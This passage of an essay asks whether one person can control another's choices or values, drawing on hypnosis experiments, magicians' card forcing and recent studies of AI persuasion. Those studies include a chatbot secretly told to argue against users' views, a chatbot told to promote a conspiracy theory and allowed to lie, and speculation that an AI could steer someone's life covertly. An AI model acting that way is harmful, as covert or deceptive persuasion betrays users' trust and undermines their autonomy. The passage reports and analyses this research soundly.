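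He asked each student to pick up a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill, then to take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand, and finally to throw the acid in an assistant's face. The experimenters had silently lowered a sheet of glass in front of the snake, and they swapped the acid for a harmless coloured liquid before the last task. Five of the six hypnotised students did everything he asked. The sixth had become so upset on seeing a harmless lizard that the experimenters stopped. All six pretenders attempted all three tasks, and some threw the beaker too.

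The pretenders' behaviour shows that people will do these things without being hypnotised, so the hypnotised students' obedience is no evidence that hypnosis has a special power. Without the pretenders, the experiment would have seemed to confirm Rowland's result. But pretenders might have had an extra reason to obey, since they were trying to fool someone. Orne and Evans therefore asked six more students, who were neither hypnotised nor pretending, in a manner that took their obedience for granted. Five attempted both acid tasks, though two of the five refused to touch the snake. In another group of six, the experimenter's manner suggested that he expected a refusal, and only one student attempted the acid tasks.

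Nearly all the students who obeyed said afterwards that they had trusted the researchers to keep everyone safe. Some assumed that someone had removed the snake's fangs or venom, and one thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. As they saw it, they had not agreed to hurt anybody, so the hypnotist had not overcome their values. The groups were small, and Orne and Evans doubted that any laboratory could find out whether hypnosis can compel people, because volunteers will always assume that a responsible scientist has taken precautions.

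### The schoolteacher and his neighbour

In *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, Orne (1972) explained why the dispute had lasted so long. When a hypnotised person refuses an order, believers can say that the trance was not deep enough, and when he obeys, sceptics can say that he wanted to do it anyway. Orne thought that hypnosis may make people a little readier to do something, as a few drinks do, but that pressure from friends is probably more effective. He compared the hypnotist to a constitutional monarch, who rules only because his subjects let him.

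Intelligence agencies could have used a stronger kind of hypnosis, but *Hypnosis in Interrogation*, a paper by Deshere that the CIA released in 1993, found little or no evidence that anyone could put a person into a trance against their wishes. Deshere tried giving suggestions to four sleeping people. Three woke up and asked belligerently what was going on, and the fourth slept through it. Therapists can sometimes hypnotise a patient who has not agreed to it by suggesting that he relax and close his eyes, but the patient already trusts them. So the Kozminskis' lawyer was not quite right that people must want to be hypnotised, though they apparently need to trust the hypnotist.

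Deshere also describes a demonstration by the French psychologist Pierre Janet. A deeply hypnotised woman used rubber daggers and sugar tablets to "murder" several people in front of judges. When some young assistants later told her that she was alone and would undress, she woke up at once, so she could evidently tell a pretended crime from a real humiliation even in a trance.

One case in Deshere's paper closely resembles that of the hypnotist's servant. A young schoolteacher became friendly with a neighbour, who hypnotised him repeatedly over five years and got him to hand over small sums of money and goods. To test his power, the neighbour planted a suggestion that the teacher would shoot himself in the left hand. The teacher shot himself in the left elbow and thought it was an accident. Finally, the neighbour had the teacher confess to crimes the neighbour had committed, and a court convicted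 the teacher.

The evidence for this story is poor. It emerged when a doctor hypnotised the teacher again and asked him to remember. Deshere himself warned that hypnotised people can lie or mix fantasy with fact. He also thought that such an intense relationship could explain the teacher's obedience without hypnosis. Orne, who reviewed the legal cases, found a long and intense relationship in every one.

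That is a good reason to doubt the power of hypnosis, but a weaker reason to doubt that one person can hold another in servitude. If the neighbour controlled the teacher through friendship and dependence, he still controlled him. In Ayer's example, a man gains a "habitual ascendancy" over another without a trance. The neighbour took money and goods but did not take over the teacher's whole life, and his hold began to weaken when a chance remark made the teacher suspicious.

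### Picking the magician's card

In magic, "forcing" means making a spectator pick a particular card while the spectator thinks the choice is free. Olson, Amlani and colleagues (2015), in *Influencing choice without awareness*, tested a version of this on campuses and streets in Vancouver. Olson, a professional magician, flipped through a deck in about half a second, showing one card for longer than the rest, and asked people to choose a card by glancing at it. Of 105 people, 103 chose that card, and 91 per cent of the 103 said their choice had been free. The researchers asked 61 of them why they had chosen it, and ten invented a reason. Most of the ten mentioned the card's bright colour, sometimes when the card was black.

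The feat was easier than it sounds, because the magician's card was probably the only one anybody could see clearly. When the researchers showed 43 students rapid series of 26 cards on a computer, with one card on screen for longer, the students chose that card 30 per cent of the time. Chance would give about 4 per cent, so the influence was real but far from complete.

Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?*, had a magician try two methods of steering people's choice of card on 31 people in a shopping mall. Flipping through the deck worked on 14. Timing his movements so that the intended card reached their fingers as they took one worked on 17. People felt about as free when the method worked as when it failed. In a laboratory version, showing a card for 120 to 200 milliseconds made people more likely to choose it without making them feel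 forced. Showing it for longer influenced them more strongly, but they noticed.

Another method relies on the spectator's laziness. The magician lays four cards in a row and asks the spectator to push one forward. The third from the left is the easiest for most people to reach. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, found that 52 per cent pushed that card, about twice the share expected by chance. Fewer people pushed it when the magician reminded them they were making a decision.

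Another method cannot fail if the magician carries it out correctly. Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn tested a version of it on about 100 people in *The Magician's Choice*. Four cards lie face down, and the magician wants the spectator to end up with one of them, the three of diamonds. He asks her to touch two cards. If the three of diamonds is one of them, he takes the other two away. If it is not, he takes away the two she touched. He then asks her to touch one of the remaining two and follows the same rule. Whatever she touches, the three of diamonds is left. On average, people rated their freedom to touch the cards they wanted at 80 out of 100. They rated their influence on the result at 53, although they had none.

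In a later experiment, Pailhès and colleagues used items that people might already like or dislike. They expected people to like an item more after seeming to choose it, but found no significant change. The magician had controlled which item people ended up with without noticeably changing what they liked.

*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a spectator whose choice is forced keeps some real freedom alongside the illusion of more. A spectator who pushes a card forward has compared four cards, settled on one and moved her own hand. In the three-of-diamonds trick, she decides which cards to touch, and the magician decides only what her touch will mean. Because she controls part of what happens, she readily believes that she controls the rest. This account fits the row of four cards well but the Vancouver experiment less well, because people who could see only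 one card had little to compare.

Toida adds that a strong feeling of having chosen does not show that an influence was legitimate, and may only show that it was hard to spot. This is another reason to distrust the contented servant's praise of his position. But few people care which card they take, and someone who can be steered towards the ten of hearts might notice at once if a stranger tried to steer him into giving up his job.

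### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slower kind of influence on a subject people do have opinions about. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. For the first four weeks, they paid the voters to use it for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it and trust it.

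For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the participants used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was told to do this only briefly, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used a normal version. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

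The researchers estimated how much each method would change a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while one open conversation would have moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

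One reason is that people seldom gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income, which it did in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the chatbot. Even then, 40 per cent never saw it. A passing mention of basic income in a chat about rent is also easy to ignore. Among people who did see the argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's.

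If the chatbot had argued more often and at greater length, people would have been more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made them slightly more inclined to call it biased and less willing to recommend it. Shalom and colleagues found the same difficulty with playing cards. Hidden influence tends to be weak because influence strong enough to be reliable tends to be noticed.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because participants answered the questions straight after it, while many in the covert group had last seen the argument days or weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues had planned to question everyone again four weeks later but decided against it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. They also chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change. On the other hand, participants knew that they might encounter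 persuasive material, and the researchers relied on an instruction alone, without training the chatbot to be more persuasive, so a determined company might have a larger effect.

The method that worked was the open one. A change of 21 points under those conditions is remarkable, but it is not covert control, because people could tell that the chatbot was trying to change their minds and could argue back. It also gave them reasons they could inspect and reject, which is what separates persuasion from manipulation according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*.

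### Controlling a choice and controlling a person

Together, these experiments support a distinction between controlling a choice and controlling a person. The magician controls a choice by arranging the conditions in which a spectator makes it, such as how long each card is visible or which cards stay on the table, and his control ends when she walks away. To control her as a person, he would have to change something lasting about her, such as what she values, so that she kept doing what he wanted in situations he had not arranged. The change would also have to persist after she had reconsidered it and heard her friends' opinions.

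Controlling a single choice can be easy, but none of these experiments produced lasting control over anyone's values, and most did not attempt it. The strongest results about lasting influence concern beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the theory and allowed it to lie, people came to believe the theory substantially more, and they trusted AI more than people whom the chatbot had argued out of the theory did. A later correction reversed the effect on belief. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days but did not make anyone's views firmer, and creating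 doubt is not enough to make someone a devoted servant.

Controlling a person one choice at a time would be hard to keep up, partly because the magician would have to be there every time. The technique would also have to keep working. If it works 98 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of working a hundred times in a row. At 52 per cent, it has less than a 4 per cent chance of working five times in a row. A master can put up with some failures, such as a badly cooked dinner, but a single failure may be enough to lose the servant if it comes on the day the servant thinks about leaving.

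A chatbot that someone consults about everything could have many more chances to influence them. Toida describes a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which an AI used magicians' techniques to guide conversations towards a result fixed in advance, and people still reported a fairly strong sense of control. If a system could do this reliably for years, with someone's work, money and friendships, the person might end up in much the same position as the hypnotist's servant, although nobody had changed what he valued. But the experiment covered only single conversations, which is far from showing that an AI could run someone's life.

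### What the experiments cannot rule out

Most of these results are averages over ordinary volunteers, and an average change of 1 percentage point could hide a few people who changed a great deal. Unlike a political campaign, which needs to move many people, a slaveholder needs only one, and he can choose that person, as the schoolteacher's neighbour did. He can look for someone lonely or unusually trusting.

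AI has already been more persuasive than human experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with professional canvassers and championship debaters, among others, in nearly 19,000 conversations. AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for a children's charity. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of such powerful persuasion outside studies. People can close a chat window, and most have little wish to discuss politics with a machine, but neither fact would protect someone who had come to rely on a chatbot as his closest friend.

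None of the experiments intervened directly in the brain the way the neuroscientists do with Plum. We therefore can't infer from the weak results of card tricks and conversation what a device that changed people's motives could do.

The longest of these experiments lasted twelve weeks, and its participants kept their families, jobs and newspapers. No ethical researcher could raise a child in isolation to see whether she would serve contentedly. Most children of Unification Church members left the church, which suggests that a controlled upbringing often fails, but those children lived among outsiders. Isolation might also protect an influence that would otherwise wear off. The people in the experiment by Costello and colleagues dropped their new beliefs because someone corrected them, and a master who controlled what his servant read and whom the servant met could prevent such a correction.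 But he would then be using the Kozminskis' methods, such as ripping out the telephone and discouraging Fulmer's sister from visiting, which a neighbour or a court can recognise much more easily than a planted wish.
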